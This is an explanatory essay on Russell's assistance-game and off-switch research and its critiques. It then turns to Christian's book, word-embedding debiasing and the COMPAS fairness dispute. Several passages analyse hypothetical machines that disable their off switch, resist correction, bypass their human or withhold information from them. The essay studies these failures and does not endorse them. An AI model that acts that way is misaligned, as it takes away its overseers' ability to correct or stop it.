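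Assistance games are still hard to solve, although the example in Russell's book is small enough to work out by hand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call exact solutions intractable in general, but they identify a class of games in which a single well-chosen human action is enough to identify the goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version played over many rounds, with a performance guarantee relative to a fixed fraction of the best achievable reward. *AssistanceZero* applies methods from game-playing AI to a Minecraft-like building task with about $10^{400}$ possible goals.

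### Paperclips and staples

Harriet goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The mixture totals 100 items instead of 90, so it is best when Harriet hardly cares which she gets.

If Harriet were alone, she would make two of whichever item she valued more, and one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. In his notes, Russell starts from that strategy, works out the robot's best reply, then Harriet's best reply to that, and repeats the process until neither player's strategy changes.

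If the robot sees two staples, it infers that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. A staple is then worth 0.75 on average, so the robot makes 90 staples, worth 67.5, rather than the mixture, worth 50. If it sees two paperclips, the same reasoning leads it to make 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes the mixture, because 90 of either item would be worth only 45.

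Harriet can now predict what each choice will lead to. If she makes two staples, she ends up with 92 staples. If she makes one of each, she ends up with 51 of each, worth 51 whatever $\theta$ is. If she makes two paperclips, she gets 92 paperclips. She picks the largest of

$$92(1-\theta), \qquad 51, \qquad 92\theta$$

The first beats the second when $\theta < 41/92 \approx 0.446$, and the third beats the second when $\theta > 51/92 \approx 0.554$. Between those thresholds she makes one of each.

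Finally, the robot rechecks its strategy. Two staples now imply that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.446, and 90 staples is still the best reply. One of each implies a value between 0.446 and 0.554, averaging 0.5, so the mixture is also still best. Neither player has a reason to change strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. In the game she makes one of each, worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. Making one of each signals that she is nearly indifferent, although she and the robot never agreed on a code. A robot running standard inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the same action that she was exactly indifferent.

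The thresholds in the book, 44.6 and 55.4 cents, match the fractions in the paper. Two of the book's other claims about this example are wrong.

Russell writes that the robot ends up acting just as it would if it knew Harriet's preferences exactly, which is very slightly wrong. A robot that knew $\theta$ would switch to the mixture at $4/9$, or about 0.444, but in the game the robot switches at 0.446. If $\theta$ is 0.445, Harriet makes two staples and the robot makes 90 more, which are worth 49.95, while the mixture would have been worth 50. The error affects about a quarter of one percent of possible preferences, and the loss in value is tiny.

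He also writes that this is the only equilibrium, which is a more important mistake. Suppose Harriet and the robot use a reversed code, in which she makes two paperclips to ask for staples and two staples to ask for paperclips. If $\theta$ is 0.2, making two paperclips gets her 90 staples and a total of 72.4, while making two staples would get her 90 paperclips and a total of 19.6. Each does best to follow the code if the other does, so this is a second equilibrium. It is only a little worse than the first, averaging about 68.3 over all values of $\theta$ compared with 69.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were more careful and called their solution the "optimal" equilibrium.

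If Harriet uses the first code and the robot uses the reversed one, she makes two staples and gets 90 paperclips she doesn't want. The solution works only if both players settle on the same code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumes someone can program both players, which they called "clearly infeasible in reality", and left the coordination problem for later. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, when the players' expectations don't match, a robot that takes a teaching human's actions at face value does better than a robot that expects teaching from a human who isn't teaching.

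The example is also weaker evidence for the value of teaching than it appears. If the robot learned nothing from Harriet, it would make the mixture every time, and their average total would be 51.5. If she simply made her two favourite items and the robot inferred her preferences from that, the average would rise to 69. Her deliberate signalling adds only another 0.27. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning therefore gets nearly all the benefit here, and the case for the game depends more on situations like the operating theatre, where a good teacher behaves very differently from someone working alone.

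### The hotel and the off switch

Russell's other worked example is about control and comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). It returns to the machine that disables people so it can fetch the coffee.

In the book's version, the robot is Harriet's personal assistant and is considering booking her an expensive hotel. The robot doesn't know $u$, the booking's net value to her, and treats every value between −40 and +60 as equally likely. It can book the hotel at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or tell Harriet the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

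Booking at once is worth 10, the average of −40 and +60. If the only alternative were switching itself off, the robot would book. Its uncertainty would make no difference, because a machine certain that the hotel was worth 10 would do the same. In general, when no further evidence can arrive, a machine can replace its uncertainty about the reward with the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this doesn't apply when there is an off switch, because a person's decision to press it is evidence about the reward.

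If the robot waits, Harriet will refuse when $u$ is negative, which has a probability of 40 percent. She will agree when $u$ is positive, which has a probability of 60 percent, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average. So waiting is worth

$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 30 = 18$$

This beats booking at once by 8, the expected loss that Harriet's veto prevents (a 40 percent chance of a bad booking times an average loss of 20).

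The general result needs no particular numbers. A rational Harriet turns any plan into whichever is better for her, $u$ or 0, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]$. Since $\max(u,0)$ is never less than $u$ and never less than 0, its average can't be less than the average of either:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\,0)$$

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without her. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks $u$ could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem in decision theory that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Their formula for the robot's incentive to wait gives 8 for the hotel, which matches the book.

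The robot gains from asking only if it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. If it is unsure whether the hotel is worth 5 or 15, it gains nothing, because Harriet will say yes either way. The incentive to ask also shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the plan is good. If the range of possible values ran from −1 to +99, booking at once would be worth 49 and waiting for Harriet's answer would be worth 49.005.

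In Russell's design, the robot defers because it is uncertain about what Harriet wants and her decision is evidence about it. Uncertainty alone wouldn't be enough. Suppose a random electrical fault, rather than Harriet, switches the robot off 40 percent of the time while it waits. Waiting is then worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, and the robot should book at once, or disable the faulty switch if it can. Harriet also switches it off 40 percent of the time, but she does so exactly when the booking would hurt her. The coffee machine was in the same position as the robot with the fault. Its reward was fixed, so a person at the switch could lower its chance of success but couldn't give it any information about its reward.

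### What "provably beneficial" means

Russell titles chapter 8 "Provably Beneficial AI" but describes the phrase as an aspiration, not a promise. He would like researchers to eventually prove that a machine with specified components, connections and learning methods will very probably behave almost as well for people as any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could. He doesn't ask for perfect behaviour, because that is computationally out of reach even in Go. He wants the theorem to hold however intelligent the components become.

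Nobody had proved anything like that when Russell wrote *Human Compatible*, and the hotel theorem is a much more limited result. In his later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell also reports that a robot solving an assistance game has non-negative value to people, given certain conditions on its starting beliefs. Both theorems are about simple games, not the design of any working system.

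Russell admits that assuming a rational human is like assuming a rigid beam in an engineering calculation, and probably much worse. No real beam is perfectly rigid, but the calculation is still useful because engineers know from experience when real beams are close enough. AI researchers have very little experience of that kind.

For the hotel example, a claim that the robot is provably beneficial depends on all of these assumptions:

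- There is one human and one machine.
- A single, unchanging reward function describes what Harriet wants, and she knows her own preferences.
- She never approves a plan that is bad for her or refuses one that is good.
- The machine's only objective is her reward.
- The machine's starting beliefs don't rule out her true preferences.
- The machine can work out its best strategy, and it predicts correctly how she will respond.
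- Asking her costs nothing. In the hotel example, a cost above 8 would reverse the result.
- Her answer is the only new evidence the machine can get, and the game ends once it has acted or switched off.
- Harriet understands the plan and knows everything relevant that the machine knows.
- The real machine has the design that the theorem describes, and keeps it.

Russell illustrates the last one with computer security. Mathematicians have proved some encryption methods secure on the assumption that the computer is purely digital, but attackers have broken these methods by listening to keyboards or measuring voltages on the power line. Similarly, a learning program that can't rewrite its own code might learn to persuade a person to rewrite it.

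Researchers took some years to examine the assumption about what Harriet knows. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted in passing that a person might know something the robot doesn't. With very capable machines, the more worrying case is that the robot knows something the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, observed in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024) that earlier theoretical work on the problem had assumed this doesn't happen.

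A separate problem is the assumption that Harriet has a reward function at all. *The Specification Trap* (2025) credits assistance games with handling uncertainty better than other approaches. But it objects that if some human values can't be measured against each other, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, then the "true utility function" the machine tries to estimate doesn't exist. Russell concedes that a "preference" is an idealisation that doesn't match reality in several ways. He keeps it as one of the assumptions he labels "otherwise we might as well go home", because he doesn't think "beneficial" means anything unless people have roughly coherent and stable preferences about the future.

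## Does uncertainty about human preferences keep a machine under control?

Uncertainty about human preferences keeps a machine under control only under fairly strict conditions. In the hotel example, the robot lets Harriet switch it off because it is unsure what she wants, believes that she knows, and has no other way to find out. Critics of Russell's proposal have mostly removed one of these conditions and checked whether the robot still lets her switch it off.

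### Harriet's mistakes

Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability $p$, however much is at stake. Good bookings, which make up 60 percent of cases and are worth 30 on average, then go ahead with probability $1-p$. Bad bookings, which make up 40 percent and cost 20 on average, go ahead with probability $p$. Waiting for her answer is worth

$$0.6 \times 30(1-p) - 0.4 \times 20p = 18 - 26p$$

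Booking at once is still worth 10, so the robot should ask only if $p$ is below 8/26, or about 0.31.

The robot can tolerate that much human error only because it knows so little. A machine should tolerate less error as it becomes more confident that its plan is good. If the robot already believes that the booking is worth between −1 and +99, waiting is worth $49.005 - 49.01p$ and booking at once is worth 49, so it should stop asking anyone who makes more than about one mistake in 10,000 decisions.

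A fixed error rate is too harsh in one respect, because people usually take more care over large decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who approves a plan worth $u$ with probability

$$\pi(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u/\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means worse judgment. With $\beta = 10$, Harriet misjudges a hotel worth 10 about 27 percent of the time, but approves one worth −40 less than 2 percent of the time. Across the whole range she is wrong in about 14 percent of cases. Waiting is then worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 if she made the same number of mistakes at random.

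For a bell-shaped belief about $u$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they proved that the robot's gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(u)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(u)$ is how steeply Harriet's chance of approving rises with the plan's value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The positive term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the plan's value. The negative term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

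Their example of a case where waiting is wrong is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. In general, a robot that is certain what someone wants has reason to wait only if that person never errs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* reaches a matching conclusion, that a robot working for someone with limited reasoning ability must model its own uncertainty explicitly if it is to stay under supervision. (The full title is *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025).)

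Most people would agree about the toddler, but the robot makes the same calculation about adults, using its own estimates of how reliable they are and how much it knows. If it is overconfident in either estimate, it takes the switch away from someone who should have it. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful once it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

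### A sign error in the reward function

The off-switch theorem also assumes that the robot's beliefs about Harriet are sound. Carey (2017) dropped that assumption in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit sceptical of Russell's approach, supported the work.

In Carey's game, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In 10 percent of games, a programmer's sign error makes the machine read the −50 as +54. The faulty machine always takes the risky action, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In half of the games with the error, or 5 percent of all games, the human loses 50. Even if every other game were worth the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

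Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine assigns a higher value to carrying on than to stopping. Carey then hard-coded the machine to obey shutdown orders. The human can now ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it does anything else. The reward is 1 in 90 percent of games and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the one situation in which the switch works, the faulty version does, and the losses return.

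Carey also tried rewarding the machine for shutting down. A large reward makes machines that work properly shut down too, so nobody benefits from them. If the reward exactly matches what the machine would otherwise have received, small incentives decide the outcome. The machine accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, and avoids the switch if it could, for example, reuse the switch's parts.

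Carey picked these numbers, so the example shows that such a failure is possible but not how likely it is. The general argument doesn't depend on them. An off switch is meant for cases where every other precaution has failed, so it should work even if the programmers got the reward function or the starting beliefs wrong. Carey would rather rely on one small module that someone has verified.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also specifies safety separately from the machine's task. It proves that no machine maximising a single reward can meet a standard set of conditions for accepting correction in every environment where it can switch itself off, tamper with its own reward, or act catastrophically. It proposes using a ranked list of separate rewards instead, in which the safety rewards rule out actions before the machine considers its task. Somebody still has to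 write those safety rewards correctly, though that may be a smaller job than describing everything people want.

Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's centre, agreed with Carey that a machine with wrong beliefs about the reward would quite likely ignore a shutdown order. Russell answers in *Human Compatible* that a machine should never assign zero probability to any hypothesis about human preferences. It could start with simple hypotheses and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain people's behaviour badly. Shah thought this could work in principle, but he doubted that it was computationally feasible and couldn't see how it would deal with preferences that change over time.

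Russell's answer would work for Carey's machine only if the machine considered the possibility that its own reward function had the wrong sign. Repeated orders to stop would then count as evidence that it did. Russell's answer wouldn't help if the bug were in the code that weighs the evidence.

There has been some progress on handling preferences that change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* allows a person's preferences to differ from one round to the next. However, its model fixes the whole sequence of preferences before play begins, so the machine can't influence what the person will want. That leaves out the case Russell worries about most, a recommendation system that changes its users.

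### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raised the objection that researchers have argued about longest. His undated article *Problem of fully updated deference* starts from the fact that a machine that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. Once the robot is sure that the hotel is good for Harriet, even a small chance that she answers wrongly makes asking her worse than going ahead.

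Suppose the robot could disable its switch, study Harriet until it knew exactly what the hotel was worth to her, and then decide. If the studying is free and reliable, this plan is worth 18, because the robot books exactly when booking is good for her. Waiting for her answer is worth $18 - 26p$. If Harriet ever makes mistakes, the robot does better by disabling the switch, even on the first day, when it is most uncertain.

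Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged an important limitation of their model, which is that Harriet's decision is the robot's only source of information. They said that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then choose what to do.

This is hard to fix by changing what the machine believes about people. The machine has a reason to defer only if it believes that people's choices are a good guide to what they want. But then it can learn what they want by watching them choose, and afterwards it doesn't need to defer.

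Shah replied that none of this is harmful unless the machine has learned the wrong thing. A machine with correct beliefs will know, by the time it stops learning, that people like being happy and don't like being killed. He made a related criticism of the off-switch game, which ends as soon as Harriet answers. In a longer game, the robot might disable the switch, do nothing or something else it is confident is harmless, and watch her until it understands why she wanted to stop it. Shah thought this wasn't great but was "hardly a catastrophic outcome".

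Russell and Yudkowsky answered each other directly in Scott Alexander's post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). The post imagines a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but is uncertain which colour that is, so it asks them and then goes ahead. Russell objected that such a machine is completely certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had given every goal except coloured paperclips a probability of zero. He added that if the designers' mistake was small enough that people still got 99.9 percent of the possible value, people would be far better off than without the machine.

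Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expected that, for any learning rule people currently know how to write, this average would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He granted that a machine with a perfect learning rule would do what people wanted, but people still couldn't correct it. If the programmers had left out one line of code, the machine wouldn't let them add it.

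Alexander concluded that they disagreed about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. If it could, Yudkowsky is right that uncertainty is no safeguard, because the machine would resist correction in exactly the cases where people needed to correct it. Russell's 99.9 percent example doesn't settle this, because he defines a small error there as one with a small effect, while his own King Midas argument is that leaving out one thing people care about can make them lose nearly everything. But Yudkowsky didn't prove his prediction that every available rule would fail badly.

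Both sides accept that an uncertain machine has a reason to accept correction while it is still learning from the people who correct it, and that afterward safety depends on whether it learned the right thing. This agreement is more limited than many readers of *Human Compatible* might suppose.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

To learn people's preferences from their behaviour, a machine has to work out which parts reflect what they want and which are mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine can't do this from behaviour alone, even if it favours simple explanations. Someone who wants $R$ and always picks the best action behaves exactly like someone who wants $-R$ and always picks the worst.

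Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) proved a similar equivalence in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, showing that any irrational human can be represented as a rational one with a different utility function. They did this so they could use game theory, which assumes rational players, but it also means that a robot watching only Harriet's choices can't tell poor judgment from unusual taste. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the earlier model counterintuitively treats a non-rational person as someone trying to minimise their own utility.

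Russell gave much the same answer to Armstrong's argument in speaking to the Future of Life Institute. It is logically possible that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, wanted to lose every game he played and was so bad at choosing moves that he kept winning. His delight at winning would then have to be another mistake. Russell thinks this makes the word "preference" meaningless. If someone resigns every time they could win in one move, it makes no sense to say they want to win. He proposes assuming "minimal rationality", which means that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Under this assumption, someone who picks a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money.

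That is a sensible assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann's point was that a machine needs to make one. Russell said that the two sides differed mainly in emphasis. The assumption also helps least with the decisions people would most want help with. Russell gives the example of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo. A machine that took his moves as evidence of his wishes would conclude that he wanted to lose, when he just couldn't calculate the winning moves. Decisions about careers, medical treatment or public policy are more like Lee's than like a choice between money and coal. To interpret them, a machine needs a detailed account of how people go wrong, which Russell expects to come from psychology.

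### Everything has to work at once

Each of these objections has at least a partial reply, but a real machine would need all the replies to work together. It would need starting beliefs that include the truth, a good model of human error, a way to keep up with changing preferences, a planner that can use all this, and a way to identify the right person in the world. If, for illustration, each of these five parts had an independent 90 percent chance of being good enough, the chance that all five were good enough would be about 59 percent.

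Yudkowsky gave a reason to take the last part on that list seriously, even though it sounds trivial. He said programmers can write a rule that scores the image from a webcam, but they don't know how to make a learning system care about the actual paperclips in front of the camera. An assistance game needs the system to care about an actual person. If the machine instead cared about the record of what Harriet types, it would have a reason to control what she types.

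The parts also depend on one another. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that what a robot should conclude from any one action depends on the human's entire strategy, as with the two codes for paperclips and staples, so a robot with a wrong model of that strategy can misread every action it observes.

Shah thought relating preferences to behaviour sounded "extremely hard to get completely right". He suggested it might not need to be completely right, since an uncertain machine would let people fix mistakes as they appeared, but it wasn't obvious to him that this would be enough. The machine accepts a correction only if it interprets the correction properly, and it does that with the same model of human behaviour that needed fixing. Shah also thought the book made safety sound too much like a matter of choosing the right objective. He expected other problems, including inner alignment,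 the problem of making the goals a trained system acquires match the objective it was trained on.

### When Ivan is affected too

With two people instead of one, the off-switch result can fail even if everyone is perfectly rational. Suppose that the hotel is worth between −40 and +60 to Harriet, as before, but that her colleague Ivan will certainly gain 50 if the robot books it. A robot that adds their interests together expects a total of 60 from booking at once. If it asks Harriet, and she thinks only of herself, she agrees 60 percent of the time, and the total averages 80 when she does. Asking is therefore worth 48, so the robot should book without asking. It is as uncertain about Harriet as before, but her refusal is no longer good evidence that the plan is bad overall.

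*Human Compatible* discusses several ways machines could serve many people, and Shah's summary lists the problems with each. If everyone has a machine that serves only its owner, the machines do most for people who care least about others. For example, if Harriet is late for a meeting with Ivan, her machine might make Ivan even later. Laws against such tricks might not help, because a very capable machine could find loopholes. A machine that gives everyone's welfare equal weight would go to Somalia, where people need more help, so nobody would buy one.

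Shah was less worried about the loopholes. People already penalise each other for antisocial behaviour that is legal, and if everyone had a capable machine, those penalties might grow stronger as the machines became more capable. That would depend on whether AI makes it easier to break social norms or to catch people breaking them. He attributed his disagreements with this part of the book to how little research anyone had done. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that the problem with one person and one machine was "relatively straightforward to solve" compared with the version with many people. That is optimistic given Carey's and Yudkowsky's arguments, but he is surely right that the version with many people is harder.

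### When Harriet and the machine know different things

Russell himself helped find two of the more surprising problems. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) studies a human and a machine that each know something the other doesn't.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files, and an assistant has a piece of code that might do it. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

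| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The average over all cases is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that any question is about modern code, so she agrees only on version 2.0. The four outcomes are +3, −1, 0 and +5, an average of 1.75. The best assistant therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

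Garber and colleagues proved that the original result holds if the person knows everything the machine knows, since the machine can then always defer. If the machine knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, but it asks about only one of the two kinds of code when she can see the whole number. Letting the machine send her short messages can also make it defer less often, although a machine that can tell her everything it knows can always defer.

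In the file example, the person would want the machine to skip the question, so skipping it isn't a failure in the ordinary sense. Garber and colleagues think it matters because a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, and a machine that bypasses people to maximise the payoff could then do harm. They say they don't know how often such situations occur in practice. Their model keeps several of the original assumptions, including a rational human, a single round and free answers, so it tests the idea under fairly favourable conditions.

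*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) identifies three reasons why a machine that shares a person's goals might hide things from her.

One reason for an assistant to interfere with what a person sees is to pass on what it knows. If Harriet is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on her computer, it can help by deleting the others. Another reason is to find out what she likes. An assistant that wants to know whether Harriet prefers one type of computer can disguise the options so that her choice reveals the answer. A third is to spare her a mistake. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth either 1 or 7 more than the other. A long manual explains which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary explains only which is better. Someone who errs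 more often when the options seem close gets 3.86 on average after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary, so the assistant should withhold the manual.

The difference is tiny, and Emmons and colleagues also found that the best pair of strategies never requires hiding things if Harriet and the machine can talk freely and Harriet acts rationally. They caution that talking takes time and that people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other. In their experiment with simulated shoppers, an assistant had a stronger incentive to interfere when it had more private information.

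One example counts in favour of assistance games. An assistant installing software can leave error messages off or turn them on first. In the best solution it turns them on, so the person can see whether the installation failed. Earlier research had shown that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's choices between pairs of its outputs, can reward a system for hiding such messages, because people give better ratings to work that appears error-free.

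### Building houses in Minecraft

Until 2025, most of this research concerned games small enough to solve on paper or in a simple simulation, with at most about 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero*, a Berkeley paper that Russell again co-wrote, tested whether the approach could work on something larger. In its version of Minecraft, a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, a person has the plan of a house and an assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses one for each wrong one.

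A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly puts blocks in the wrong place and loses points, so the algorithm learned to build almost nothing. A better method separated guessing the plan from choosing what to do. It extended AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, with a neural network that predicts both the plan and the person's next action. A search procedure then uses those predictions to look ahead. In tests with a simulated human, this assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the human's work from about 200 building actions to 158.

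The Minecraft assistant partly answers a complaint in the Astral Codex Ten post that nobody knew how to put uncertainty about human goals into a system trained by modern methods. Russell had replied that this was true only of pure deep learning, and had pointed to AlphaZero, which combines learning with old-fashioned search. The Minecraft assistant also combines learning with search.

The researchers also had to simulate the human, and their results bear on Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. Simulated builders that only tried to maximise reward predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than people do. Models trained to imitate recordings of five people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with some planning. So even in a block-building game with a visible plan, people are not modelled well by assuming they are nearly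 rational, though a modest amount of data is enough to produce a usable model.

Finally, real people built the same house alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with the expert. They rated the helpfulness of the new assistant at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections; for example, if it built the walls too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

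These results show that an assistance game can produce a useful helper in a fairly complex setting, which had been in doubt. They are weaker evidence about control. The assistant had no off switch to disable and no way to deceive anyone, and it knew the exact form of the reward except for the plan. The researchers also didn't compare it with full RLHF, which they said was hard to apply to their game. The old problem can also return easily. To help the standard algorithm, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, and noted that this could be dangerous because such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

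### What the research has achieved, and who uses it

Russell's programme has produced a precise account of when a machine has reason to accept correction, and his own group has done much of the work showing where that account fails. The programme hasn't produced the theorem he hoped for, which would cover real machines of any level of intelligence, and nobody has used it to build a general-purpose assistant.

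There is little sign that leading laboratories train their main models this way. In 2025, *AssistanceZero* described RLHF and its variants as part of the dominant method for training general assistants, and assistance games as "poorly studied". This is indirect evidence, since companies don't publish everything they do, but a paper promoting the approach would probably have mentioned a major laboratory that had adopted it.

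Emmons and colleagues say that RLHF can be seen as an algorithm for solving an assistance game, because the system learns a hidden reward from people's choices. On that view, laboratories already use a limited form of Russell's idea. But RLHF doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about what the user wants, and Russell's off-switch argument depends on that uncertainty.

*AssistanceZero* sketches how someone might train a chatbot on an assistance game instead. One language model would play a person with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over many turns, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to fool the simulated person, since the judge would know the real task. It could still gain by fooling the judge, and somebody would have to write the task descriptions that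 the judge relies on.

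## What does The Alignment Problem cover, and how much machine learning does it teach?

*The Alignment Problem* has nine chapters in three parts. "Prophecy" contains Representation, Fairness and Transparency, "Agency" contains Reinforcement, Shaping and Curiosity, and "Normativity" contains Imitation, Inference and Uncertainty. Russell's proposal comes up mainly in the last two chapters. In the first seven, Christian teaches a good deal of ordinary machine learning, usually through the stories of the people who developed it.

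Christian's account of neural networks is typical. He told Wiblin and Harris that Walter Pitts, who helped invent them in the early 1940s, was a homeless teenager in Chicago, and that his co-author, the neurologist Warren McCulloch, became a kind of foster father to him. In the model they published, an artificial neuron adds up the numbers it receives and sends a signal onward only if the total passes a threshold. Modern networks use smoother responses, but the response still can't be linear, because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can.

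### Word arithmetic and the COMPAS dispute

The Representation chapter is about systems that learn the wrong thing from their examples. Christian's cases include Google's photo software, which labelled Black people as gorillas, and face recognition that fails on minorities. A more technical case is word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers so that a program can do arithmetic with meanings. In one program that learned its embeddings from ordinary text, "doctor − man + woman" gave "nurse".

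One remedy starts by finding the direction in this space that corresponds to gender, for example by subtracting the list for "he" from the list for "she" and scaling the result to length 1. If $g$ is that direction and $w$ is the list for "nurse", the corrected list is

$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

which has no gender component left. Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor Blog, said in his *Book review* that Christian gives enough detail for him to mostly work out how to implement such fixes, at least in a simple system. He also thought the results were messy. The corrected system treated "grandmothered in" as just as good a phrase as "grandfathered in", and whether "rabbi" should have a gender depends on the branch of Judaism. The formula can remove gender from any word, but somebody has to choose the words.

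The Fairness chapter covers a harder conflict, over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the rating meant the same thing for both races, because about the same share of black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Christian presents the criticism first and the case for COMPAS some pages later.

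Both sides had their facts right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the two claims on ProPublica's data on 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. She proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that passes Northpointe's test can't also have the same rates of both kinds of error for the two groups.

Her proof relates four quantities that anyone can measure for each group. The base rate $p$ is the share of people who reoffend. Precision is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and it is what Northpointe compared. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates high risk. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk, and it is what ProPublica complained about. They are tied together by

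$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

Suppose a score has a precision of 0.75 and a true positive rate of 0.6 in both groups, but half of one group reoffends and only a quarter of the other. Counting 100 people from each group gives the same answer as the formula:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 25 |
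| Reoffenders rated high risk (60%) | 30 | 15 |
| Everyone rated high risk, if 75% of them reoffend | 40 | 20 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 10 of 50 | 5 of 75 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

Someone who will never reoffend is three times as likely to be rated high risk in the first group as in the second, even though the score has the same precision in both groups and identifies the same share of reoffenders. A court could remove this difference by rating ten more non-reoffenders in the second group as high risk. That group's false positive rate would rise to 20 percent, but its precision would fall to 50 percent, and a judge would need to know a defendant's group to interpret a high-risk rating.

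In the Broward County data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The gap ProPublica reported was larger because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

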